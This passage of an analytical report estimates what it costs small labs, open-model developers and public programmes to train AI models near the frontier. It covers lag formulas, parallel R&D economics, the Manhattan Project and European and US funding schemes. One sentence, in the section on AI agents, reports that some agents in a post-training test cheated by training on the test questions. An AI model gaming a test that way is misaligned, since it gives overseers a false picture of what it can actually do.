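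The figure also excludes salaries, but they would change it less. Even if all of Mirendil's roughly 20 employees had worked on the project at $330,000 a year each, the median that Cottier and colleagues assumed, three and a half months of their time would have cost $1.9 million. Their experience at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI is harder to price. Spending $10 million in three and a half months is a rate of $34 million a year, so a team with a $10 million annual budget could afford one such project a year and nothing else. Mirendil has moved on to two larger models and has not said what they cost.

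Magic, another startup that builds coding models, makes an even stronger claim. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the operations, for roughly $0.5 million. It also reports that a run costing about $4 million beat every publicly available open base model on the same kind of prediction test. These figures cover single runs. Magic had raised $465 million by August 2024, so developing the method probably cost far more.

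Two companies have reported similar results, which makes each result more believable. But both specialise in code and tested prediction mostly or entirely on code. DeepSeek's model also had to learn general knowledge and several human languages, so a developer can match one part of it without paying for the rest.

The *Thomson technical report* describes how Thomson Reuters, a company outside the AI industry, used a similar sum to further train two open-weight Qwen models. Fewer than 40 engineers and scientists did the work over three months, using at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each chip cost $5 an hour, the compute cost no more than $4 million.

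### University and public models

Ai2 used about $20 million worth of chip-hours on Olmo 3, including $3.5 million for the final runs. Ai2 has more public money than most universities. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year.

Ai2 reported that its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model scored about 77% on the 2024 questions of AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. OpenAI's o1 had scored 74% at its full release in December 2024, 11 months earlier. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Olmo 3 scored about 58%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from June 2024, 17 months earlier. A small team can improve a model's mathematics cheaply with reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Knowledge of science depends more on the size of the model and its training data.

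EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus on the public supercomputer Alps. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. This training required 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about $12 million of computing at 35% utilisation. The project's technical report estimated that such a run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which would raise the cost to $21 million. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Apertus scored somewhat under 70%. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022, scored 70%.

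Apertus cost more to train than Olmo 3's final runs but was further from the frontier. Its developers had other goals. They left out websites whose owners had refused permission for AI training, even if the refusal came after the data was collected, and they included text in more than 1,000 languages. They also didn't train it to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and that kind of training accounts for much of Olmo 3's strength in mathematics.

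Startups can also work at this scale. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model that the US startup Arcee AI began releasing in January 2026. Arcee said the whole effort cost $20 million, including salaries, data and several smaller models. It compared Trinity Large with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was already behind the frontier when it was released nine months earlier.

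### DeepSeek's and Moonshot's low figures

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million. In its technical report, it calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure is plausible for a final run. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which requires 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the reported hours imply a utilisation of about 35%.

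DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out staff, data and the purchase of the cluster. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of research compute as those at the companies Denain and Wu examined, the research compute behind V3 cost $25–58 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, although the company used them for much more than one model.

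DeepSeek reported an even lower training cost for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. In a *Nature* paper that September, it put the cost at $294,000, for 147,000 H800-hours at the same $2 an hour. But R1 started from V3, and the final training runs for the two models cost $5.9 million in total, again excluding experiments.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to the software developer Willison. Magic matched the model with half of GPT-3's training compute and estimates that V4 Pro used about 50 times as much, or 8 × 10²⁴ operations. That much compute would cost $15 million at 35% utilisation and $2.35 per GPU-hour, or $25 million at Magic's own cost per operation. By these rough estimates, V4 Pro's pre-training cost three to five times as much as V3's whole final run.

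The best-known training cost for a Moonshot model is $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CNBC reported in November 2025 from an unnamed source. Moonshot replied that the number wasn't official and that a training cost is hard to state because so much of it is research and experiments. As with V3, the number is consistent with the cost of the final training run. K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That run would cost $4.8 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

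Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If Moonshot pre-trained it on 15–40 trillion tokens at $2.35 per GPU-hour, that run cost $18–47 million. Reinforcement learning and experiments add to this, so a year of Moonshot's research compute very probably costs over $100 million. MiniMax and Z.ai are in the same cost range.

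The results at this level are close to the frontier. Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on a later version of the index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

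### Why the frontier gets dearer while each level gets cheaper

GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million in early 2023. DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million 21 months later and was the better model. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of four tests, almost the same as GPT-4's successor GPT-4o, at 95.5. The cost of matching GPT-4 therefore fell at least threefold a year. If GPT-4's cost is doubled to put it on the same rental basis as V3's, the fall is 4.4-fold a year. Grok 4 came out seven months after V3, and its final run cost an estimated $490 million.

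Followers use better methods to save money, but leaders keep spending and use them to build more capable models, because customers pay the most for the most capable model. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a market in which a task becomes much cheaper once open models can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that seem to agree on three- to fourfold: Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a study of AI prices. But the price study measured the cost of running models, so the agreement is weaker than it seems.

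Higher estimates compare finished models. MIRI got its 60-fold figure by finding the model that reached each score with the least training compute, fitting a line through the successive records, and averaging across score levels with subjective weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also compared individual models and found falls ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median around tenfold, but warns that it had few data points and that the method is unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that most estimates for pre-training are several-fold a year, and also advises against trusting the exact numbers.

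Comparisons of finished models include gains from post-training and better data, which older estimates mostly miss. But these comparisons also count distillation as an algorithmic improvement. A small model trained on a large model's outputs seems to need very little training compute, even though someone first had to pay to train the large model.

Small teams may also benefit less than any of these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between model size and data. A team training with 10²³ operations would gain less from these changes than one training with 10²⁶.

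Cheaper chips also lower training costs. Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year, which, combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, cuts costs 4.5-fold a year. A team that rents chips may have to wait for the hardware savings, since the rent of an H100 rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026.

### The cost of running a model

The price of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen faster than the cost of training it, by most estimates. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, cost $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

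The price of a newly reached level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. That part of the fall reflects lower profit margins and doesn't make training any cheaper.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell five- to tenfold a year. To separate the causes, it restricted the data to open models, where competition keeps margins low, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. It attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

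Spending more on training can lower running costs. A small model trained on far more text than usual can match a larger one and cost less to run. So a 13-fold fall in running cost doesn't mean a laboratory can train the same model for a thirteenth of the money.

Not all buyers see a 13-fold fall in price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at a fixed score, while Zhu follows the whole market, including customers who move to better models that use more tokens. A laboratory that needs a fixed level of performance and is willing to switch suppliers will see its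 prices fall much faster than Zhu's average.

### How long a small budget has to wait

Suppose the first model at some level cost *C*, and the cost of reaching that level falls by a factor *d* each year. After *t* years it costs *C* ÷ *d*ᵗ. A team with *B* to spend can afford it when this equals *B*, so:

wait in years = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*d*)

For a level that first cost $1 billion, the waits are:

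| Team's budget | *d* = 3 | *d* = 10 | *d* = 20 | *d* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 9 months | 7 months |
| $500 million | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a team with ten times the budget of another is only a year ahead of it at *d* = 10. The rate of progress matters at least as much as the budget, and it is less certain.

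*C* and *B* must cover the same expenses, so if *C* is the price of a final run, *B* must be the part of the budget left for that run. A team that spends four-fifths of its budget on experiments has one-fifth left, which adds ln(5) ÷ ln(*d*) years to its wait. That is 1.5 years at *d* = 3 and eight months at *d* = 10.

The wait applies to one fixed level. To find how far behind the frontier a team is at a given moment, the calculation also needs the growth of frontier costs, *g*. If a frontier run costs *C* today, one from *L* years ago cost *C* ÷ *g*ᴸ, and reaching its level has since become *d*ᴸ times cheaper. Setting the result equal to *B* gives:

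lag in years = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*g* × *d*)

If *g* is 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a team with $10 million would be 2.0 years behind a $1 billion frontier at *d* = 3 and 1.3 years behind at *d* = 10. If its budget stayed fixed, the lag would grow by about six months a year at *d* = 3 and four months a year at *d* = 10.

### Comparing the formula with real models

Raschka measured lags in this second sense. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

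| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service 12 days before the weights came out, so Moonshot was really about 52 days behind. The average lag since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index is longer, at four months. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to R1's release in January 2025.

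Olmo 3 fits the lag formula well. Its final runs cost about $3.5 million, compared with $490 million for Grok 4's. The formula gives a lag of 17 months at *d* = 10 and 25 months at *d* = 3, and the measured lag was 11 to 17 months. For Apertus, the formula gives only 12 to 19 months, but the measured lag on MMLU was almost three years. The difference suggests how much its developers' other goals added to its lag.

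Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged the frontier by 95 days, less than the formula predicts. With $18–47 million for its pre-training and the same $490 million for the frontier, the predicted lag at *d* = 10 is 8 to 11 months. But $490 million may be too high a figure for the frontier here, because GPT-5 did slightly better than Grok 4 on an estimated eighth of the compute. If a frontier run costs an eighth of $490 million, the predicted lag is one to four months, which includes Kimi K3's actual lag. That would mean the leaders spend most of their extra money on experiments and inference rather than on the final run.

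The lag doesn't depend only on money. Amazon can spend far more than Moonshot, yet its Ergo came out 175 days behind. The three-month lag is also for the best open-weight models of their time, mostly from developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more, so it doesn't show what a team with $10 million should expect.

### What shortens the wait, and what lengthens it

Distillation may explain part of Moonshot's speed. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the company denies this and attributes K3's improvement to its own changes in architecture and optimisation. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro supports the denial, because it appeared after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. That is some evidence that Moonshot can improve a model without help from a stronger one, but it doesn't show how K3 reached its level, since K3.1 Pro builds on K3.

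Published methods spare new teams some experiments. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their designs in detail, and Ai2 also releases its data, code and intermediate model versions. Experiments used over 80% of the chip-hours for Ai2's Olmo 3, and a new team can reuse their results. The leading companies with closed models publish much less, so a new team has to rediscover some of their methods at its own expense.

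A chip shortage can delay even a team that has the money. US export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to chips, and domestic chips don't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 puts the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world. Small teams elsewhere more often have trouble with contract terms, since renting a few hundred chips for three months costs more per hour than reserving them for longer.

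### What small budgets do well without frontier training

Much useful research, including work on new training methods, needs no frontier training run. *Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, from the small US laboratory Nous Research, reports that pre-training runs two to three times faster if the model reads and predicts groups of neighbouring tokens together for the first 20–40% of training, then returns to single tokens. The laboratory tested this on a model with 10 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. To reach the same accuracy, the modified run read 2 trillion tokens and the ordinary run 1.05 trillion, but the modified run took less time because it handled several tokens at once. Larger developers can adopt such a method after testing it at their own scale.

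Research on finished models is cheaper still. A team could put 1,000 questions to a model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond for 40 cents. The same test would have cost $300 in January 2025. Researchers who need to look inside a model can use one with open weights. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Developers with much larger budgets trained most of those models, but anyone can study or adapt them for the price of the card.

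AI agents may extend what a few people can do, although the evidence changes quickly. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, March 2026) described a test in which agents had to post-train small base models by themselves. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the models' own developers had reached 51.1%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. Seven months later, Mirendil reported that agents had done nearly all the engineering for Mirendil-Base. An experienced researcher still directed them, and the compute cost millions of dollars.

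## What would a coordinated programme pursuing several approaches cost?

A follower can work cheaply because another developer has already shown which methods succeed. A government or foundation that wants a new method lacks that evidence. It may have five plausible proposals and no reliable way to rank them. It can fund only one, try them in turn, or fund several at once.

Economists have studied whether to fund one approach or several since the early Cold War, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing designs to develop. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the funder wants a large technical advance, cannot tell which design is best, and can build prototypes for a small fraction of the finished system's cost.

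### How many approaches are worth trying

If *n* approaches are independent and each has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The *n*th approach only matters if all the others fail, so it adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. With a 20% chance for each:

| Approaches | Chance that at least one works | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 | 36% | 16 points |
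| 3 | 49% | 13 points |
| 5 | 67% | 8 points |
| 10 | 89% | 3 points |

It pays to add another approach as long as the extra chance of success is worth more than the trial costs:

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *V* > *c*

Here *V* is the value of a working method minus the cost of scaling it up, *c* is the cost of one trial, and *p* is the chance that a trial succeeds. If *V* is $20 billion and *p* is 20%, a funder should try 15 approaches at $150 million each, seven at $1 billion each, or two at $3 billion each. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, also found that the best number of trials fell as the cost of each one rose, using a "dartboard experiment" in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest.

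Trying approaches in turn costs less, because the funder can stop at the first success. With five approaches that each have a 20% chance of success, it would pay for 3.4 trials on average instead of five. But if each trial takes three years, the search would last ten years on average. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 proposal for a European programme by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, rejects this option because a latecomer trying approaches one by one would probably never catch up.

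### A staged budget

Suppose a funder pays five teams $50 million a year each for three years, for a total of $750 million. The funder then spends $10 billion scaling up the best approach, which brings the total to $10.75 billion. Scaling up all five from the start would cost $50 billion.

| Plan | Total cost | Chance of success | Cost ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale up one approach without a trial | $10 billion | 20% | $50 billion |
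| Try five, then scale up the best | $10.75 billion | 67%, if the trials identify a method that works | $16 billion |
| Scale up all five | $50 billion | 67% | $74 billion |

If none of the five looks promising, the funder can also stop after spending $750 million. This option lowers the expected cost of the staged plan to about $7.5 billion.

The trial stage costs $250 million a year, a little more than Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to June 2025. If each team spends half its money on staff, it has $75 million left for compute over the three years. That buys 4 × 10²⁵ operations at $2.35 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation. A team that uses a fifth of these for its largest training run can train a model with about a sixtieth of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

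### When small trials pick the wrong method

The staged plan saves money only if results at a sixtieth of the scale help predict results at full scale, and they may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, so a small trial would have understated it.

Teams can reduce this problem by training each method at several sizes and comparing how quickly the methods improve. Juijn and colleagues point out that researchers have found scaling laws, regular relationships between compute and performance, for many kinds of model. Suppose that method B makes 20% more errors than method A at the size of the trial, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts B's errors by 21% and A's by only 11%. B would overtake A at about 34 times the trial's compute, so it would be the better method at 60 times. A funder that compared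 only the final scores from the trial would choose A. Extrapolation can still fail, for example if a method only begins to work above a certain size.

Trials don't have to be very accurate to be worth their cost. If they provide no information, the funder picks blindly and has a 20% chance of success, but spends $10.75 billion instead of $10 billion. The trials only need to raise that chance to 21.5% to match the untested gamble on cost per success. The danger is that, when planning, a funder may believe it has a 67% chance when the real figure is much closer to 20%.

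It would help to add an intermediate stage in which the funder gives two finalists $1 billion each before choosing between them, for a total of $12.75 billion. Germany's Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, SPRIND, is running a staged competition on a much smaller budget. According to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), ten teams began work in July 2026 and will compete for 24 months.

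| Stage | Teams | Funding for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | Up to €3 million | €30 million |
| Second | Up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| Third | Up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

SPRIND's Next Frontier AI programme costs about €125 million in total, or $143 million at $1.14 per euro, the rate used for all conversions below. Taking all ten teams through every stage would cost €265 million. To qualify, a team had to propose at least a tenfold improvement in something essential, such as data efficiency or energy use. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI applications open* excluded incremental improvements to existing designs. The selected teams' projects include robots that learn models of the physical world, systems that keep learning after training, and models trained on the weights of other networks.

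Each of the three winners will have received €26.5 million by autumn 2028. SPRIND then plans to help each one raise up to €1 billion from public and private investors, 38 times as much. Those investors will have to judge the methods from experiments that cost less than Trinity Large or about as much as Olmo 3.

### Approaches that fail together

The 67% figure also depends on the five approaches being independent, which they rarely are in AI. All five may rely on neural networks, the same public data and the same chips, so one hidden problem could cause all five to fail.

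Suppose there is a 50% chance that such an obstacle exists, in which case every approach fails. If it doesn't exist, each approach has a 40% chance of working. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the five works is now 46%. The fifth approach adds less than 3 points instead of 8. The chance never exceeds 50%, however many approaches the funder adds.

A funder can lower this risk by choosing approaches that would fail for different reasons. Competing companies have less reason to do so. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argue that rival teams tend to choose projects that are too similar, even though the possible ways to attack a scientific problem are often public knowledge. Juijn and colleagues make the same complaint about AI companies, which in their view mostly take the easiest route and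 copy one another. The neolabs are a partial counterexample because several are betting on unusual methods, but many of those bets, such as automating research with AI agents, resemble each other.

Coordination also takes time and money. Teams have to write reports, and experts have to review them. If the programme owns one cluster, five teams must share it, and each may have to wait for chips while another finishes a run. Closing a project may be the hardest part, because its staff, its university and its home country will all want it to continue. If the programme can't close projects, it will have to pay to scale up all five after their trials.

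### The Manhattan Project paid for several routes at full scale

The best-documented case of parallel development on this scale is the US project to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 its scientific leaders had five possible ways to produce the material for a bomb, couldn't tell which would be fastest, and recommended pursuing all five. Three separated the rare explosive form of uranium from the common one, and two used reactors to make plutonium. The leaders dropped one separation method, the centrifuge, within months and kept one type of reactor as a small backup. In 1944 the project added another separation method, thermal diffusion.

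Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending up to the end of 1945:

| Item | Cost, then-year dollars | Share of $1.89 billion |
|---|---|---|
| K-25, uranium separation by gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12, uranium separation with magnets | $478 million | 25% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| S-50, uranium separation by thermal diffusion | $16 million | 1% |
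| Headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge, site of the three uranium plants | $156 million | 8% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Clinton Laboratories, with a pilot reactor | $27 million | 1% |
| Everything else | $64 million | 3% |

The Manhattan Project cost $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, and prices have roughly doubled since then. The four production sites took 74% of the money. Los Alamos, Clinton Laboratories, and research and development together took 9%.

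In the staged example above, trials make up 7% of the total, which is close to the Manhattan Project's research share. But the Manhattan Project built three very large plants and a small one before anyone knew which would work. Its leaders spent the extra money to save time because they feared that Germany would have a bomb first.

The routes were also useful in combination. By 1945, S-50 was enriching uranium slightly, K-25 was enriching it further, and Y-12 was completing the enrichment, so the Hiroshima bomb contained material from all three. If the project had closed all but one of the plants in 1943, it might not have had enough enriched uranium in time. After the war, K-25 proved much cheaper to run than Y-12, which stopped most of its separation work at the end of 1946. The $478 million spent on Y-12 had mainly made enriched uranium available sooner.

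Work on a second design also saved the plutonium bomb. In 1944 Los Alamos found that its simplest design, which fires one piece of material into another, wouldn't work with plutonium from Hanford's reactors. A small group had been studying a harder design, implosion, since 1943, and the laboratory reorganised around it. The group had cost very little compared with the $390 million plutonium plant, which would otherwise have had no use.

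An AI programme would have a large advantage over the Manhattan Project because a data centre can train almost any kind of model, whereas the K-25 plant could only enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. Five approaches would need five research teams, but they could share data centres unless they had to run at full scale at the same time or needed new kinds of chip. If one approach fails, the programme can give its chips to another.

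### Earlier national AI programmes

Governments have run large AI programmes before, though none came near the scale of today's private spending.

| Programme | Years | Budget | Average per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982–1992 | Over ¥50 billion, or $300–400 million | $30–40 million | Working parallel computers and software, but little commercial use |
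| US Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | $100 million | Advances in parallel computing and speech recognition, but not the machine intelligence it aimed for |
| EU's Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | €607 million, including €406 million from the EU | €61 million | Brain atlases and a shared research platform, but no simulation of a human brain |

The Fifth Generation project relied mostly on one approach, logic programming, in which a computer derives answers from stated facts and rules. The project built special machines to do this quickly. That took ten years, and in that time ordinary processors became so much faster and cheaper that few customers had a reason to buy special machines.

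The Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the US military research agency DARPA, funded many projects at once, but they were parts of one plan more than alternatives to each other. New chips would support new computers, which would run new AI software, which would steer an autonomous vehicle and advise pilots. When a programme needs every part to work, funding many teams does not spread its risk, because the probabilities multiply. Five parts that each have an 80% chance of being ready in time give the whole programme a 33% chance, whereas with five alternatives at 80% each, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

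In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and the way its leaders made decisions. An independent review led the project to replace its leadership structure, and it moved from simulating a whole brain towards building research tools. Each change of direction affected many people because the project had over a hundred partner institutions.

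Three programmes with different aims aren't enough to show that public AI projects usually fail. All three also had far less money than a serious attempt would need today. The largest spent $100 million a year, not adjusted for inflation, which is what Anthropic now spends on compute in a day.

### The plan for a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European physics laboratory that runs particle accelerators too expensive for any one country. Proposals for an AI equivalent have ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion, according to Juijn and colleagues, whose own plan for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has the most detailed budget:

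| Item, over three years | Cost |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Networking | €5 billion |
| Staff (3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year) | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Maintenance and administration | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

The stated assumptions imply somewhat more for networking (€5.6 billion) and less for energy (€0.9 billion), but the total is the same. Capital expenditure is €24.5 billion, or 78% of the total.

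Each superchip contains two B200 chips, so the whole order equals about one million H100-equivalents. Juijn and colleagues chose that number to be competitive with leading companies in 2026. It is about what Epoch AI estimates Meta Superintelligence Labs was using at the end of 2025, and less than Anthropic or Google DeepMind had. But the leaders have kept growing, and Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 alone were $17.5 billion, compared with $12 billion a year for the plan.

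Juijn and colleagues' plan would fund three to ten programmes on neglected ideas. Their four examples are combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, building systems with mathematical proofs of safety, building systems that imitate human reasoning step by step, and studying what happens inside models. They argue that Europe shouldn't try to beat US companies at their own methods, since those companies have more experience and better infrastructure.

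*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institution would run. Programme directors, modelled on DARPA's, could award grants, hire people and set their own direction. Each director would first have to defend a plan before independent experts, and DARPA-style projects normally end after five to seven years. At least 25% of staff and computing would go to foundational research, because directors might otherwise favour quick results.

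Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if only 10% of programmes met their goals. At that rate, ten independent programmes have a 65% chance of at least one success, while three have a 27% chance. More programmes also mean fewer chips for each. Juijn and colleagues estimated that 40,000 superchips could train a model to match those that leading companies were then developing. Five programmes could have that many each, but ten could have only 20,000 each. The leadership could give most of the chips to whichever programme was ready to scale up, but it would again have to choose well based on small trials.

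The institution would also have to spend more after the initial €31.5 billion. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, so the institution would soon need to replace its most expensive equipment.

### What governments are funding now

On 2 December 2026, seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years and that governments will add time on public computers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion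 and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million GPU-hours a year. That is enough to run about 11,400 chips all year, and would cost about $235 million to rent if the chips are H100s. With €160 million a year from private partners, EFAI would have the equivalent of roughly $420 million a year. This is more than the $250 million a year that the five trials in the staged example cost, but it would cover only four days of Anthropic's compute spending. EFAI is meant to study new designs, such as models of the physical world, so it could pursue several approaches, but it doesn't have the money to scale one up.

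Most of the EU's larger sums are for computers. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that the European Commission offered €10 billion in July 2026 towards seven "gigafactories", which are large AI data centres. A wider €50 billion investment plan, covered in CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026), also includes quantum computing. A separate EU scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Raise the bar submission*.

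The US government's Genesis Mission has a larger budget, but it funds many approaches to science rather than rival ways to build frontier AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 278 newly selected projects and contributions from more than 15 agencies. The projects apply AI to problems such as childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of materials.

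The $5 billion is also only partly new money. It covers research awards, datasets and facilities that agencies contribute. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found that most of the Department of Energy's early funding for the mission came out of its regular budget. The department had awarded $320 million for a shared platform and was offering another $294 million to research teams. If the 278 projects share the $294 million, each gets about $1 million on average.

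The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum* requests $1.2 billion for a new office in fiscal year 2027, partly to fund several AI supercomputers. FedScoop reported that the same budget would cut the department's Office of Science by 13% to $7.1 billion. That cut is about $1.1 billion, almost as much as the new office would receive.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is closest to the DARPA model. The government gave it £800 million for its first years to spend on high-risk research in many fields. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which had £59 million according to Juijn and colleagues, funds research into ways to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. Its £42 million Scaling Compute programme aims to make AI hardware far cheaper. ARIA funds several teams within such programmes, but their budgets are for research and wouldn't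 pay for frontier training.

| Programme | Budget | Main use of the money | Rival approaches to building AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI, as Juijn and colleagues propose it | €31.5 billion over three years | Chips and buildings (78%) | Yes, three to ten |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion at the start | Research laboratory and computing time | New designs, within one laboratory |
| SPRIND's competition | €125 million over two years | Research teams | Yes, ten at the start |
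| EU gigafactories | €10 billion from the EU | Data centres | No |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Research awards, data and facilities for science | No |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Research teams | Several teams on one broad idea |

The only programme that would both explore several approaches and have the computers to scale one up is the one that nobody has funded.

### One large programme or many small ones?

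Supporters of a joint programme think Europe has spread its money too thinly. Juijn and colleagues cite an alliance of 16 countries that planned to build language models in their own languages with less than €100 million in total. They would build one to five large sites rather than spread chips across all the member countries, because chips that train one model together need very fast connections. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in the news outlet Science|Business, calls for a single research centre and criticises the Commission's existing initiatives as far too small.

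Critics doubt that Europe needs a new institution. *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Research Professional News, 2025) reported that Kimmo Koski, who heads Finland's CSC computing centre, wanted the EU to make better use of EuroHPC, its existing supercomputing partnership. He also asked what the extra computing capacity would achieve. But EuroHPC is a weak alternative for frontier training. When Juijn and colleagues wrote, its eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, most from older generations.

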